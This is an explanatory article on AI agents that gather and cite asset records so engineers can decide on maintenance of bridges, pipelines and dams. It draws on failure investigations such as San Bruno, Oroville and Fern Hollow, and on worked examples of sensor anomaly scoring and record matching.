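# Evidence-linked AI decision support for critical infrastructure: AI agents that assemble the case, engineers who decide

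## What does it mean for an AI to assemble the case and an engineer to decide?

Evidence-linked AI decision support uses artificial intelligence to help maintain bridges, pipelines, dams, power grids, railways and nuclear plants. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can search records and run software tools in several steps towards a goal. The agent gathers what an operator knows about a structure or piece of equipment, writes up the findings, links each claim to the record that supports it and proposes what to do. A qualified engineer then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and is responsible for the result.

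An asset is any physical item that an operator must keep safe and working, such as a bridge, transformer, pump or length of pipe. The agent writes a case, which consists of claims about an asset, the evidence for each claim, the counter-evidence, the gaps and a proposed action. The deciding engineer is the person who rules on the case.

### How operators look after assets

Asset management is a cycle in which inspectors examine an asset, engineers judge its condition and estimate the risk, and someone decides whether to monitor, restrict, repair or close it. Where failure could kill people, the law often dictates parts of this cycle. For US road bridges, the federal rule *Inspection procedures* (eCFR) requires authorities to inspect each bridge, document its condition and calculate the load it can safely carry. If that load is below the legal truck weight, they must post a weight limit within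 30 days, and they must close any bridge that can carry less than 3 tons.

The US rule for gas pipelines, in FindLaw's copy from January 2025, has a similar structure. Operators may monitor some dents without repairing them, must repair others within a year, and must repair the most dangerous defects at once, with the pipe at reduced pressure or shut down until the work is done. Most of the conditions for immediate repair are technical, such as a dent with signs of cracking, but the last covers anything that the operator's own evaluator judges to need immediate action.

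To decide which assets come first, operators estimate risk. The National Academies' *Transmission Pipelines and Land Use* (2004) gives the usual definition, the severity of an event's impact multiplied by its likelihood:

risk = probability of failure × consequence of failure

Suppose that one transformer has a 2% chance of failing this year and that its failure would cost £1 million, so its risk is £20,000 a year. A second transformer has only a 0.1% chance of failing, but it feeds a hospital and a rail line, and its failure would cost £50 million. Its risk is £50,000 a year, so it ranks first even though it is in better condition. Pipeline operators rank stretches of pipe in the same way, according to the *Fact Sheet* on risk assessment from PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator. They then act to reduce the likelihood of a leak, its consequences or both. Replacing corroded pipe makes a leak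 less likely, while a valve that closes faster limits the damage.

These judgments depend on several kinds of records. Inspection reports describe what someone saw and measured on a given day. Work orders list the maintenance jobs that crews were told to do and what they did. Operators usually keep them in a maintenance management system, a database that also holds inspections and asset details. Sensor histories hold readings such as temperature or vibration over months or years. Drawings show the asset as designed, and standards set the limits it must meet.

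A single judgment can need more than one source of information. For example, eCFR defines a load rating as an analysis of a bridge's safe carrying capacity that uses the bridge's plans and adds measurements from an inspection. With the plans alone, an engineer could not account for strength lost to rust. Collecting the information can take so long that the law sets a deadline. After testing a pipeline's soundness, a US gas operator normally has up to 180 days to learn enough about a defect to determine whether it is a potential threat.

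### Gather, propose, decide

The pattern has three parts. In the first, the agent gathers records and cites them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory, repeating this loop until it reaches a stopping condition. On a bridge, an agent might read the latest inspection report, find a thickness measurement, look up the original thickness in the drawings and then search for any repairs made in between. Each step builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake, such as opening the records of the wrong beam, can carry through to the conclusion. The citations let the engineer open the same records and check for such mistakes.

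The agent also proposes an action. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a tool in which a maintenance worker selects an asset and gets an overall condition category, the reasons for it and a ranked list of recommendations.

The engineer makes the decision, and needs the authority to reject the AI's proposal and enough access to the records to test it. Under the doctrine of responsible charge in US licensing law, an engineer must likewise control the work and be able to answer questions about the decisions made in it.

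### A specimen case

The invented case below concerns a two-lane road bridge that rests on steel girders, the long beams under the deck. The web is a girder's upright plate, and a bearing is the support under the girder's end.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Corrosion has thinned the web of girder 3 at the east bearing since engineers last calculated the load rating. |
| Supporting record | Inspection report, 12 May 2026, page 9: the inspector measured a web thickness of 0.31 inches. |
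| Supporting record | Load rating calculation, March 2017, page 4: the engineer used the original thickness of 0.50 inches. |
| Record that points the other way | Work order, September 2023: a crew bolted strengthening plates to girder 3, "east end". |
| Gap | No photograph or drawing shows where the plates sit, and the 2026 inspection report does not mention them. |
| Proposed action | Recalculate the load rating within three months. Leave the bridge open to all traffic meanwhile, because the plates make up for the lost steel. |
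| Engineer's decision, 20 May 2026 | Changed. Recalculate the rating, but limit trucks to 15 tons from today until an inspector has found the plates and measured the web again. Reason: nobody reported seeing the plates in May, so they cannot count towards the bridge's strength yet. Signed, with name and licence number. |

Both supporting records show that the web has lost 38% of its thickness. The three-month deadline is also supported, because the federal bridge rule sets that limit for a new load rating when a bridge's condition has changed enough to need one. The last clause of the proposal is an unsupported claim, meaning that the cited evidence does not establish it. The work order is evidence that a crew fitted plates, but nothing in the file shows that the plates cover the corroded steel or are strong enough to replace it. The engineer found the problem by comparing the proposal with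 the gap listed just above it.

An omission would have been harder to catch. If the agent had missed the inspector's measurement, the case might have shown a bridge with a valid load rating and a recent repair, and every citation in it would have been correct. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, also says that when AI tools supply information, missing or slanted information can be substantially harder to identify than wrong information. An engineer can check a wrong number against the page it came from, but would look for a missing record only after suspecting that it exists.

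### Alarms, search tools and automatic control

Operators already use several kinds of software that overlap with this pattern. An alarm, for example, goes off when a reading crosses a limit. It shows the engineer where to look but includes no argument about the cause or the remedy.

A risk score also gives no argument, though it condenses much more information. The Energy Networks Association's *CNAIM v3.0 methodology changes explained* describes the three indices that Britain's electricity networks use to rate each asset. A health index relates to the probability of failure, and a criticality index covers the consequences for safety, the environment, the network and costs. A risk index combines them into a sum of money. Scores like these let a company rank thousands of transformers on one scale, which would be hard to do with written cases. But an engineer who doubts a score cannot see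 from the number alone which inspection or assumption raised it.

A search assistant finds the records and may summarise them, but proposes nothing. According to Adelard, a tool that only retrieves documents is relatively easy to justify on safety grounds in some cases, but one that processes or summarises them is much harder to justify.

An autonomous controller makes the decision and carries it out. Nuclear plants already have protection systems that operate by themselves when a measurement passes a set limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* classes that as automation, because people wrote the rule in advance. It reserves the word "autonomous" for systems in which training on data has determined both when the machine acts and what it does.

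Nuclear regulators and their advisers have drawn up scales of how much an AI system may do. Adelard's has four levels (information, advice, limited control and full autonomy). An AI that assembles the case for an engineer to decide belongs under advice, where a person must actively accept any suggested action. On the NRC's scale, it comes under "collaboration" when plant safety is at stake, where algorithms make recommendations and a human decision-maker vets them and carries them out. Neither scale measures how much of an argument the system gives, so a system can meet the definition of advice and still give an engineer almost nothing to check. Adelard's advice level, for example, includes a security camera that highlights a person in its picture.

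An older model fits the pattern more closely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Here the agent does most of the gathering and analysis and proposes an action, and people do the rest.

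The decision stage can be automated to different degrees. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, reproduces a scale on which the computer suggests many alternatives at level 2, recommends one at level 4, and carries out its recommendation at level 5 if the human approves. The specimen case is at level 4. If the engineer's click on "accept" also sent out the repair crew's work order, the system would be at level 5, although the screen might look the same.

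Some designers choose to stay lower on the scale. GridOptions, a tool for the control rooms of electricity transmission grids, shows operators the evidence for and against several options instead of giving them one recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in such a control room, and argues that the format draws on operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool.

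Scales of this kind are better for describing a system than for predicting how well people will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning report, from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, that human factors models have been of little use in forecasting performance. But the four functions do show how much happens before the engineer chooses. In the specimen, the engineer overruled the agent using records the agent had selected. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking, could make that dependence worse.

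### From expert systems to agents

Programs that advise engineers and give reasons date back at least to the expert systems of the 1980s. Developers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules. One rule might be that if a motor runs hot under a light load, a blocked cooling duct is a likely cause. Adelard classes expert systems as symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, as opposed to systems that learn from data. A user could ask why an expert system had reached a diagnosis and see the rules it had applied. However, people had to write every rule and keep it up to date, which was laborious. The programs could also make little use of an inspector's handwritten remarks.

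Machine learning removed much of the rule-writing. A model could learn from past sensor readings which patterns tend to come before a breakdown and predict when a pump would need attention, but it typically returned a number with little explanation. Language models then made it practical for software to use the free text in which inspectors and repair crews record much of what they know. Agents can also find that text, query databases and run calculations.

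An expert system displayed the rules that had produced its answer. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion, so in this respect the newer systems are weaker. Al-Refai and colleagues therefore distinguish stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that someone can test. The citations in a case have to make that testing possible.

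### Three promises

Supporters of the pattern expect it to save time, improve decisions and make it clearer who is accountable for them. An engineer could spend hours finding the 2017 calculation and the 2023 work order for one girder, and an operator may have hundreds of bridges.

An engineer who sees more of the evidence, including the evidence against the proposal, should make better decisions, but only if they examine it. Adelard asks whether the people who use such tools will have the time, experience and knowledge to spot wrong information, and points out that a company may adopt AI to handle more work or to employ less skilled and cheaper staff. If managers use all the time saved on collecting records to give each engineer more cases, engineers will have no extra time for checking. The danger is greater because, in Adelard's view, it is very unlikely that engineers can establish enough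 confidence in an AI component by itself. The safety argument therefore has to cover the whole system around it, and the engineer's review is a large part of that system here.

Accountability should become clearer because the case preserves the evidence, the proposal, the decision and the reason for it in one place. Al-Refai and colleagues list what this requires, including a traceable history of the agent's tool use, logs that reveal tampering, and clear boundaries of responsibility. With such a record, an investigator could establish who approved a repair and what was on the screen at the time. It is much harder to tell from a log whether the engineer had understood the case before approving it.

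## What goes wrong when the evidence on an asset is scattered?

People who argue for AI-built cases assume that engineers sometimes decide badly because they cannot see all the evidence. Failure investigations can test this assumption because investigators establish what was in the owner's files and how the owner responded. Four American failures show how much a better-assembled case might have helped.

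In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) that the pipe broke at a defective weld. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), could have seen the defect when it installed the section in 1956.

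In February 2017, part of the main spillway at California's Oroville Dam broke up while releasing floodwater. The lake then rose over an emergency spillway that had never carried water, and the hillside below eroded so quickly that officials told about 188,000 people to leave. The federal regulator required the dam's owner, the state's Department of Water Resources, to have outside experts find the causes (Independent Forensic Team, 2018).

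The other two failures involved bridges. *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021), by the consulting engineers WJE, is about a bridge over the Mississippi that Arkansas and Tennessee closed in May 2021 after inspectors found a fracture in a steel member that holds one of its arches together. The repair cost $10 million and the bridge stayed shut until August, according to *National Roadshow Series* (2022), a presentation by Tudor, the director of Arkansas's transport department. In January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Nobody died, but the NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) lists two serious injuries.

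The table sorts the main causes by what had happened to the evidence.

| Failure | Nobody collected it | It was wrong | Nobody brought it together | People had it but did not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Bruno | A pressure test of the pipe | PG&E had recorded a welded pipe as seamless | | |
| Oroville | Close inspections of the steep part of the spillway in many years | Memos described weak rock as resistant to erosion | Rock samples, drawings and reports of cracks and leaks | Managers let the lake rise against geologists' advice |
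| Interstate 40 | A full view of the beam in 2019 and 2020, by the inspector's account | Inspections reported no problem | Images that showed the crack | |
| Fern Hollow | The thickness of the remaining steel and of the asphalt | The weight limit, and the list of critical parts | Corrosion findings, the list of critical parts and the state's repair priorities | The city left the legs unrepaired for more than 14 years |

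An agent that searches and compares records can help most with the third kind of cause, where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together. It may make the second kind worse by backing an old error with a tidy argument and a citation.

### Measurements nobody took

US and Californian regulators exempted older pipelines from pressure testing, in which an operator fills a pipe with water and checks that it holds at higher than normal pressure. The NTSB concluded that a test would probably have revealed the defects in PG&E's pipe at San Bruno, but there was no test result to find in the company's files.

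At Fern Hollow, inspectors photographed holes in the bridge's steel legs but did not clean off the rust and carefully measure the remaining sound metal. The city also did not know how much asphalt the bridge was carrying, because its records of four resurfacing jobs between 1983 and 2009 did not show how much material crews had removed or laid. When engineers calculated the bridge's load rating in 2014, they used the 3 inches of asphalt in the original design. After the collapse, NTSB investigators measured nearly twice that.

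An agent can still help here by pointing out the gap in the evidence. If its case had shown the 3-inch figure beside the uninformative paving records, an engineer would have had a reason to drill into the asphalt and measure its thickness. But the agent would first have to recognise that the figure was an assumption, since it looks the same as a measurement in a calculation.

### Errors that gain authority

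PG&E's electronic mapping system, its main source of information about its pipelines, listed the San Bruno section as seamless. The company repeated this to investigators after the explosion, although the wreckage had visibly split along a seam. In the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*, officials said a visual inspection could easily have found the defective welding.

If an engineer had asked an agent about that pipe in 2009, the agent could have reported that the pipe was seamless and linked the claim to the company's database. The citation would have matched the database, so checking it would not have exposed the error. The engineer might also have found a written case with a link more convincing than the database field alone.

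The 26-ton weight limit at Fern Hollow would have caused the same difficulty. It came from the 2014 calculation, in which the NTSB found three errors. Besides the error about the asphalt, the engineers had assumed that cross-braces were stopping the legs from buckling, when the bridge by then had only cables, which gave too little support. They had also modeled the holes in each leg as a slight thinning along its full length, which hid the places where the leg was weakest. With all three errors corrected, the safe load would have fallen below 3 tons and the city would have had to close the bridge. The bus that was on the bridge when it fell weighed about 22 tons, so an agent comparing it with the posted limit would have found nothing wrong.

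Agreement between several records can also be misleading. Arkansas's close-up inspections of the Interstate 40 bridge in 2019 and 2020 both missed the fracture. ARDOT, the state's transport department, found that the same employee had carried out both, and it dismissed him. He said safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the crack, according to *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* in the construction trade magazine ENR. Whatever the reason he missed it, the second clean report added little evidence because the same inspector had produced the first.

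The Fern Hollow inspectors rated the bridge's main structure 4 ("poor") in every report from 2011 to 2021. The Federal Highway Administration later judged that the inspectors' own findings justified a 3 ("serious") or a 2 ("critical"). The same engineer signed the reports from 2015 to 2019. At Oroville, the Independent Forensic Team found that reviewers had cut and pasted some descriptions from one report into the next.

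An agent that counted each of these reports as separate confirmation would become more confident with every copy. To avoid this, the agent needs each record's provenance: where it came from, who made it and when, and what anyone has done to it since. Two reports by one inspector, or five reports containing the same paragraph, should count for little more than one.

### How much inspectors disagree

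Even careful inspectors who work independently rate the same bridge differently. In a study published in 2001, the Federal Highway Administration asked 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies to carry out ten inspection tasks at seven test bridges. They all had the same information, instructions and tools. US inspectors rate the condition of a bridge's main parts from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Each part in the study received four or five different ratings, according to UTRC, a university transport research centre.

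About 68% of the ratings fell within one point of the average and 95% within two. *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, a 2004 paper on the same experiment, also reports the 95% figure. For a part with an average rating of 5 ("fair"), 95% of the ratings would lie between 3 ("serious") and 7 ("good"). The results also varied with the inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic and the light.

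Inspectors rated Fern Hollow a 4 when they should have rated it a 3. The NTSB concluded that a rating of 3 or 2 would have led to closer monitoring and perhaps to closure. A one-point difference is well within the ordinary disagreement that the 2001 study found.

UTRC described that study as the only available measure of how reliable highway bridge inspectors were. It also doubted that the results applied to New York, which has a more demanding inspection programme, so it planned a study there. Agrawal, its author, describes a system in which inspectors rate up to 47 elements of each bridge on a scale from 1 (failed) to 7 (new). Rating more elements gives an agent more detail, but each rating is still one person's judgment.

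If a bridge's rating falls from 6 to 5, the steel may have deteriorated, or a different inspector may have rated it. This limits what an agent can infer from the bridge's history. A case that reports the fall as deterioration needs firmer evidence, such as thickness measurements taken at the same spot or photographs from both years.

### Correct evidence in separate files

Oroville is the strongest case for assembling evidence better. Geologists who explored the site in 1948 and 1961 found rock weathered tens of feet deep in places. A 1962 report warned that weathered rock would erode faster and needed protection wherever erosion was critical. Interim reports in 1962 and 1964 contained detailed borehole logs, but the final geological report omitted them and opened with a description of hard, dense rock. After construction, the department's geologists came to believe that the hillside was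 solid rock under a few feet of soil.

Staff later had evidence against this belief in their own documents. In 2005, after outside groups had questioned the emergency spillway's safety, a department memo concluded that the bedrock would not erode, although the attached borehole logs showed relatively deep weathering. The federal regulator received the memo and, as far as the Independent Forensic Team knew, did not notice the contradiction. A 2009 study assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of material could wash away, but one of its tables showed soil and weathered rock up to 36.5 feet deep.

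In 2014 a panel considered how the dam might fail. It essentially identified both of the failures that began in 2017 but ruled them out, largely because it accepted the prevailing view of the rock. It was also looking mainly for failures that would release the whole reservoir. When water ran over the emergency spillway, the flow was less than 4% of the spillway's capacity as given in a 1970 report.

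The evidence on the main spillway was just as scattered. The design placed drains partly inside the concrete slab, which made the slab thinner above them. Since 1969, inspectors had reported cracks along the drain lines and large flows from the drains. Construction maps showed weak rock under part of the slab. The team found no record that anyone had reviewed the slab's design, construction and performance in detail. It concluded that such a review would probably have shown how these facts were connected.

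The documents were spread across several divisions and offices, and the file meant to hold the key information on the dam lacked the drawings of the slab. An agent with access to all the documents could have put the memo beside its attached logs, or the 4-foot assumption beside the 36.5-foot entry, and either comparison would then have been simple.

An agent could also have got the answer wrong. If it had searched for recent statements about the rock, it would have found the 2005 memo, the 2009 study and the 2014 panel, all in agreement. To reach the right conclusion, it would have had to read the attachments and give borehole logs from the 1960s more weight than a later panel of experts. The investigators knew which structures had failed, which no agent would have known before the failure. Even so, they spent thousands of hours, interviewed more than 75 people and were still finding relevant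 information in the last weeks.

The Interstate 40 crack poses a different problem, because the evidence was in pictures. The weld probably cracked within hours of being completed, and an ultrasonic inspection in 1982 missed the crack, Arkansas Business reported from the state's investigation. The fracture was visible in images from as early as 2016, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*, and a contractor's drone filmed it in May 2019 during a separate inspection. By the time inspectors noticed the fracture in 2021, it had gone through two of the beam's plates and nearly halfway across a third, ENR reported.

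Nobody had turned those images into a written finding. An agent that searched only text would have found clean inspection reports and no mention of a crack. To find the crack, it would have needed the contractor's video and the ability to recognise a crack in it and tell which beam it showed.

At Fern Hollow, three documents would have been enough to raise the alarm. Some inspection reports called the bridge's legs fracture-critical, meaning they were steel parts under tension whose failure could bring down part or all of the bridge. The official plan of fracture-critical parts omitted the legs because the engineer who signed it in 2016 believed they were only under compression. Pennsylvania's maintenance guide gave corrosion holes in fracture-critical parts as an example of damage that needed action within seven days, but the inspectors had given the holes in the legs a lower priority, which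 allowed 24 months.

An agent could have noticed that the reports and the plan disagreed, and that the urgency of the repair depended on which was right. The NTSB concluded that if the plan had included the legs, the repairs would probably have received top priority and been acted on within a week. The city had completed its other top-priority jobs, so assembling the evidence better might well have prevented this collapse.

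### Warnings without action

Even so, the NTSB named the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations as the underlying cause. Inspectors asked for repairs to the legs in every report from 2007 to 2021 except one. They also recorded the hole in the southwest leg growing from 2 by 4 inches in 2005 to about 12 by 12 inches.

Part of the trouble was that urgent and less urgent work went through different channels. Pennsylvania's tracking system generated reports only on the two highest priorities. A senior state bridge engineer said that lower ones "fall off of any type of report". An agent could report those items too, with the age of each request and the measurements that showed the damage spreading.

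A well-argued case for repairs would not have supplied the money for them. Pittsburgh spent about $1.2 million on inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges in the four years from 2018 to 2021, and slightly more than that in a single year after the collapse. The NTSB thought it unlikely that even accurate measurements of the remaining steel would have changed the city's response. If so, the city might have left a well-argued case waiting, as it did the earlier recommendations.

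After the main spillway at Oroville broke, engineers and geologists went back to the old records, recognised how poor the rock was and argued against letting the lake reach the emergency spillway. But operations staff feared that releasing more water down the damaged main spillway would flood the power station. Managers sided with the operations staff and cut the flow.

At that moment the water level threatening the power station was already falling. Several people involved in the decision were surprised to learn this from the Independent Forensic Team months later. The managers had received the geological evidence but did not find it persuasive, and a measurement that weakened the opposing argument had gone unnoticed. A case that included both might have helped, but someone would still have had to decide within hours whether to risk the power station or an untested hillside.

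### Traceable, verifiable and complete

The San Bruno explosion led to an early legal form of evidence linking. *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, a federal account of the accident, describes how the NTSB wrote to PG&E in January 2011 about contradictions between the ruptured pipe and the company's records. The NTSB urged PG&E to search for every drawing, specification and record of construction, inspection, testing and maintenance on certain pipelines, mostly in populated areas, whose pressure limits were not based on an earlier pressure test. The records had to be "traceable, verifiable, and complete". PG&E was then to use them to calculate each line's highest safe operating pressure, based on its weakest section.

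The federal pipeline regulator later adopted the phrase in its rules, which now apply it to records of properties such as a pipe's diameter, wall thickness and seam type. Under the regulator's guidance, a record is traceable if it links clearly to original information about the pipe, such as a document from the mill that made it. The record is verifiable if separate documents confirm it, and complete if a signature, date or similar mark shows it was finished.

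A database entry that listed a pipe as seamless, with no supporting evidence, would fail this standard. An agent's citation would also fail if it linked a claim only to a database entry. The citation has to lead to the original document, and a second source has to support the claim. Requiring a second source would also have exposed the copied descriptions at Oroville, because a copy is not separate confirmation.

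In the standard, "complete" describes a single finished record, so a file of complete records can still lack the one that matters. A signed record can also be wrong. For example, an engineer signed the Fern Hollow plan, which left out the legs.

The NTSB therefore told PG&E that if it could not find adequate records, it should set the pressure limit by testing the pipe, first with a brief spike of high pressure and then with a longer test using water. An agent could likewise propose a measurement instead of a conclusion whenever a claim that matters for safety depends on a record it cannot trace or confirm.

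## How does an agent build a case from asset records?

IBM's Condition Insight Agent runs inside a maintenance management system and writes a short case on any asset an engineer selects. O'Donncha and colleagues, who built it, describe it in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*. Ordinary software first turns the asset's records into an evidence packet, a structured file of facts. A language model then writes the case from the packet alone. The software follows fixed steps, so the same records always produce the same packet, and an engineer can trace a figure in it to the original readings or work orders.

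A hypothetical pump, P-204, supplies cooling water to a power station, and its vibration has just risen. An agent must find the pump's records, summarise its sensor readings and compare them with the known ways a pump can fail. It must then weigh the possible explanations, propose an action and state what information is missing.

### Finding the right records

The same pump may be P-204 in the maintenance management system, CWP2 in the sensor system and "no. 2 cooling pump" to the repair crews. O'Donncha and colleagues report that sensor systems use inconsistent names and that the links between sensors and assets are often partial or ambiguous.

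In *Plant Memory*, Raj (2026) tackles the same problem in the work orders of a rice-processing plant, where one entry reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". Raj's software expands the abbreviations (this entry records a bearing change in the parboiling area) and then looks for the asset in the plant's register. Each kind of match has a fixed confidence score: 0.98 for a matching location code, 0.85 for a nickname with a clue to the area, 0.50 for a nickname that could still mean more than one machine, and 0.45 for an approximate spelling.

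These scores need to stay with the record when the agent adds it to the case. If the agent attaches another pump's repair history to P-204, every citation will still lead to a genuine work order, so the engineer can catch the mistake only by noticing that the order is for a different machine.

Work orders can also be labelled inconsistently. In the records that prompted Raj's design, some bearing replacements were labelled "preventive" and similar jobs "corrective", so a program that counted repairs by label would get the wrong total. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, used a language model and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then applied them to old, unlabelled orders for chillers, which are large cooling machines. Software could then count and compare the orders. For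 one chiller, this showed that routine jobs were spread fairly evenly through 2017 while repairs clustered in the summer.

A language model can also misread the work orders. Raj tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on synthetic work orders and found it less accurate than hand-written rules on every field. When the two disagree, Raj's system therefore keeps the rule's answer, lowers its confidence by 0.15 and moves it up the queue for a technician to check.

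### Summarising the sensor readings

Condition Insight does not give the language model raw sensor histories. Its software first converts them into descriptions such as "steady", "drifting upwards" or "sudden change". For a gauge, such as a thermometer or a vibration sensor, it calculates how unusual each reading is:

z = (reading − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings scatter around their mean. If the absolute value of z exceeds a chosen threshold, the software marks the reading as an anomaly.

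Suppose the pump's last eight monthly vibration readings, in millimetres per second, are 2.1, 2.2, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 4.0. Their mean is 2.375 and their standard deviation is 0.663, so for the last reading:

z = (4.0 − 2.375) / 0.663 ≈ 2.45

The vibration has nearly doubled in a month, yet a common threshold of 3 would not flag it. No final reading could reach that threshold, because with n readings z cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.47 for eight readings.

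Suppose all the readings but one are equal and the last is higher by d. The last reading is then d(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is d/√n. Their ratio is z = (n − 1)/√n, which doesn't depend on d, so a bigger jump gives the same z. The limit is 2.85 for ten readings and 3.02 for eleven, so z cannot reach a threshold of 3 on monthly data until the eleventh month.

The problem is that the unusual reading raises both the mean and the standard deviation used to test it. If the software used only the seven earlier readings as its baseline, z would be about 19.

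As a second check, Condition Insight calculates the change from each reading to the next. The last change is 1.9, and none of the earlier ones exceeds 0.2. But the software filters out shifts that are neither sustained nor large enough to matter in practice, so whether it catches the jump depends on how its developers have set the filter. If both checks missed the jump, the software would label the vibration as normal in the packet. The model would repeat this in the case, with a correct citation, and the software would make the same mistake every time.

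Counters need different treatment. A pump's total running hours only go up, so the latest reading is normally the highest and its z would mean little. The software examines the increase between readings instead. A fall suggests that someone has reset or replaced the counter. A long flat stretch means the pump has been idle or the counter has stopped working, and the readings alone can't show which.

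A sensor can also fail in a way that hides a fault. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (Li, Yuan and Wang, 2026) describes a wind-turbine gearbox for which diagnostic software reported no faults over a month. The vibration signal was severely distorted on all 31 days, so the researchers' system marked the diagnosis as unreliable and recommended inspecting the monitoring equipment first. A summary that gave only the fault count would have made the gearbox look healthy. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and did not measure how often their system's summaries are right.

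### Linking symptoms to failure modes

Higher vibration could come from a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft or a loose mounting. An agent can look up possible causes in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table in which engineers list the ways each component can fail, with causes, effects and remedies. Specialists also make tables showing which sensors can reveal which failures. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) gives the example of a power sensor that helps to detect imbalance in a turbine, and describes building such tables as labour-intensive.

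Condition Insight links the asset's work orders to the failure mechanisms in its FMEA. The wording rarely matches. For example, a crew might write "DE brg noisy, greased" where the FMEA has "bearing wear from poor lubrication". The software therefore converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

It then matches the two sets of texts with a method called unbalanced optimal transport. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from depots to customers at the lowest total cost. Here the work orders are the depots, the failure mechanisms are the customers, and the cost of a match is the squared distance between the two embeddings. The software looks for the set of matches, T, that minimises:

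C·T − εH(T) + ρ₁KL(T1, w) + ρ₂KL(Tᵀ1, m)

C·T is the total cost of the matches. H(T) is their entropy, which is higher when a work order's weight is spread over several mechanisms, so this term makes the software less likely to assign an ambiguous order to a single mechanism. The two KL terms are penalties that grow as the weight matched from each work order (w), or to each mechanism (m), departs from its starting weight.

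Because these are penalties and not strict requirements, the software can leave part of a work order unmatched. An order to repaint the pump's guard describes no failure, but strict requirements would force the software to match it to one. In the simplest version, with one work order, one mechanism and only the cost and the first penalty, the matched share of the order is e^(−C/ρ₁). If ρ₁ is 1, a close match with a cost of 0.2 keeps 82% of its weight, while a distant one with a cost of 3 keeps 5%.

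Similar wording is still weak evidence of a cause. An order to replace a bearing will closely match "bearing wear" even if the crew replaced a sound bearing as a precaution. The FMEA also limits what the agent can suggest. IBM's developers use it to rule out implausible explanations, but this could also exclude a real fault missing from the table.

### Writing the case

The finished packet for the pump might contain the following entries. The categories are IBM's and the contents are invented.

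| Part of the packet | Entry for pump P-204, end of September |
|---|---|
| Asset details | Cooling-water pump, 14 years old, running, high priority |
| Work orders | Nine in two years, of which three were repairs. March: "DE brg noisy, greased". August: "coupling realigned" |
| Meters | Vibration rose from 2.1 to 4.0 mm/s in September after seven steady months |
| Alerts | None |
| Failure modes | Bearing wear: inspect, replace if worn. Coupling misalignment: measure, realign |
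| Health score | 71 out of 100, where higher is better |

IBM's prompt, the standing instructions to the language model, restricts the model to the facts in the packet. It also requires the answer to include an overall condition, the reason for it, key insights, recommendations and a level of confidence. The model must rate the condition as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", using criteria in the prompt based on signs such as overdue work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and unusual readings.

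A separate program applies the same criteria as fixed rules and compares its label with the model's. The developers use any disagreement to find errors in the model's reasoning and improve the prompt. Because the comparison covers only the label, it would miss an error if the program and the model both labeled P-204 "Needs Attention" but the model attributed a coupling fault to the bearing. Catching that error requires checking each claim in the case.

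A good case on the pump would set out more than one explanation for the vibration. The bearing was noisy in March, which suggests wear. But the vibration rose the month after a crew realigned the coupling, so poor alignment is also plausible. The sensor could also be faulty. IBM's output format has no separate field for rival explanations.

Raj's system ranks the possible causes by how often they appear in past failures. Each failure adds 1 to the score of its recorded cause if a person has verified that cause, or the software's own confidence if nobody has. Suppose P-204 has had three earlier failures with a recorded cause. Two were due to misalignment, one verified and one with a confidence of 0.95, and the third was due to poor lubrication, also with a confidence of 0.95. Misalignment then scores 1.95 out of 2.90, or 67%, and lubrication scores 33%.

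A technician can also tell the system what usually causes a failure. Once someone verifies that statement, it adds a weight of 2 to the cause named. If the technician on P-204 named lubrication, lubrication's score would rise to 2.95 out of 4.90, or 60%, and overtake misalignment, so one person's experience would have outweighed two work orders. That may be right, but the engineer needs to see that the technician's statement changed the ranking. The percentages are shares of the recorded evidence, not probabilities, so a dangerous fault that crews have seldom recorded will score low.

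The proposed action should help decide between the explanations. A technician could take a second vibration reading with a handheld instrument, which would show whether the sensor is faulty. The technician could also measure the bearing's temperature and the coupling's alignment. Condition Insight bases its recommendations on the remedies in the FMEA, but some of these, such as replacing the bearing, make sense only if the diagnosis is right.

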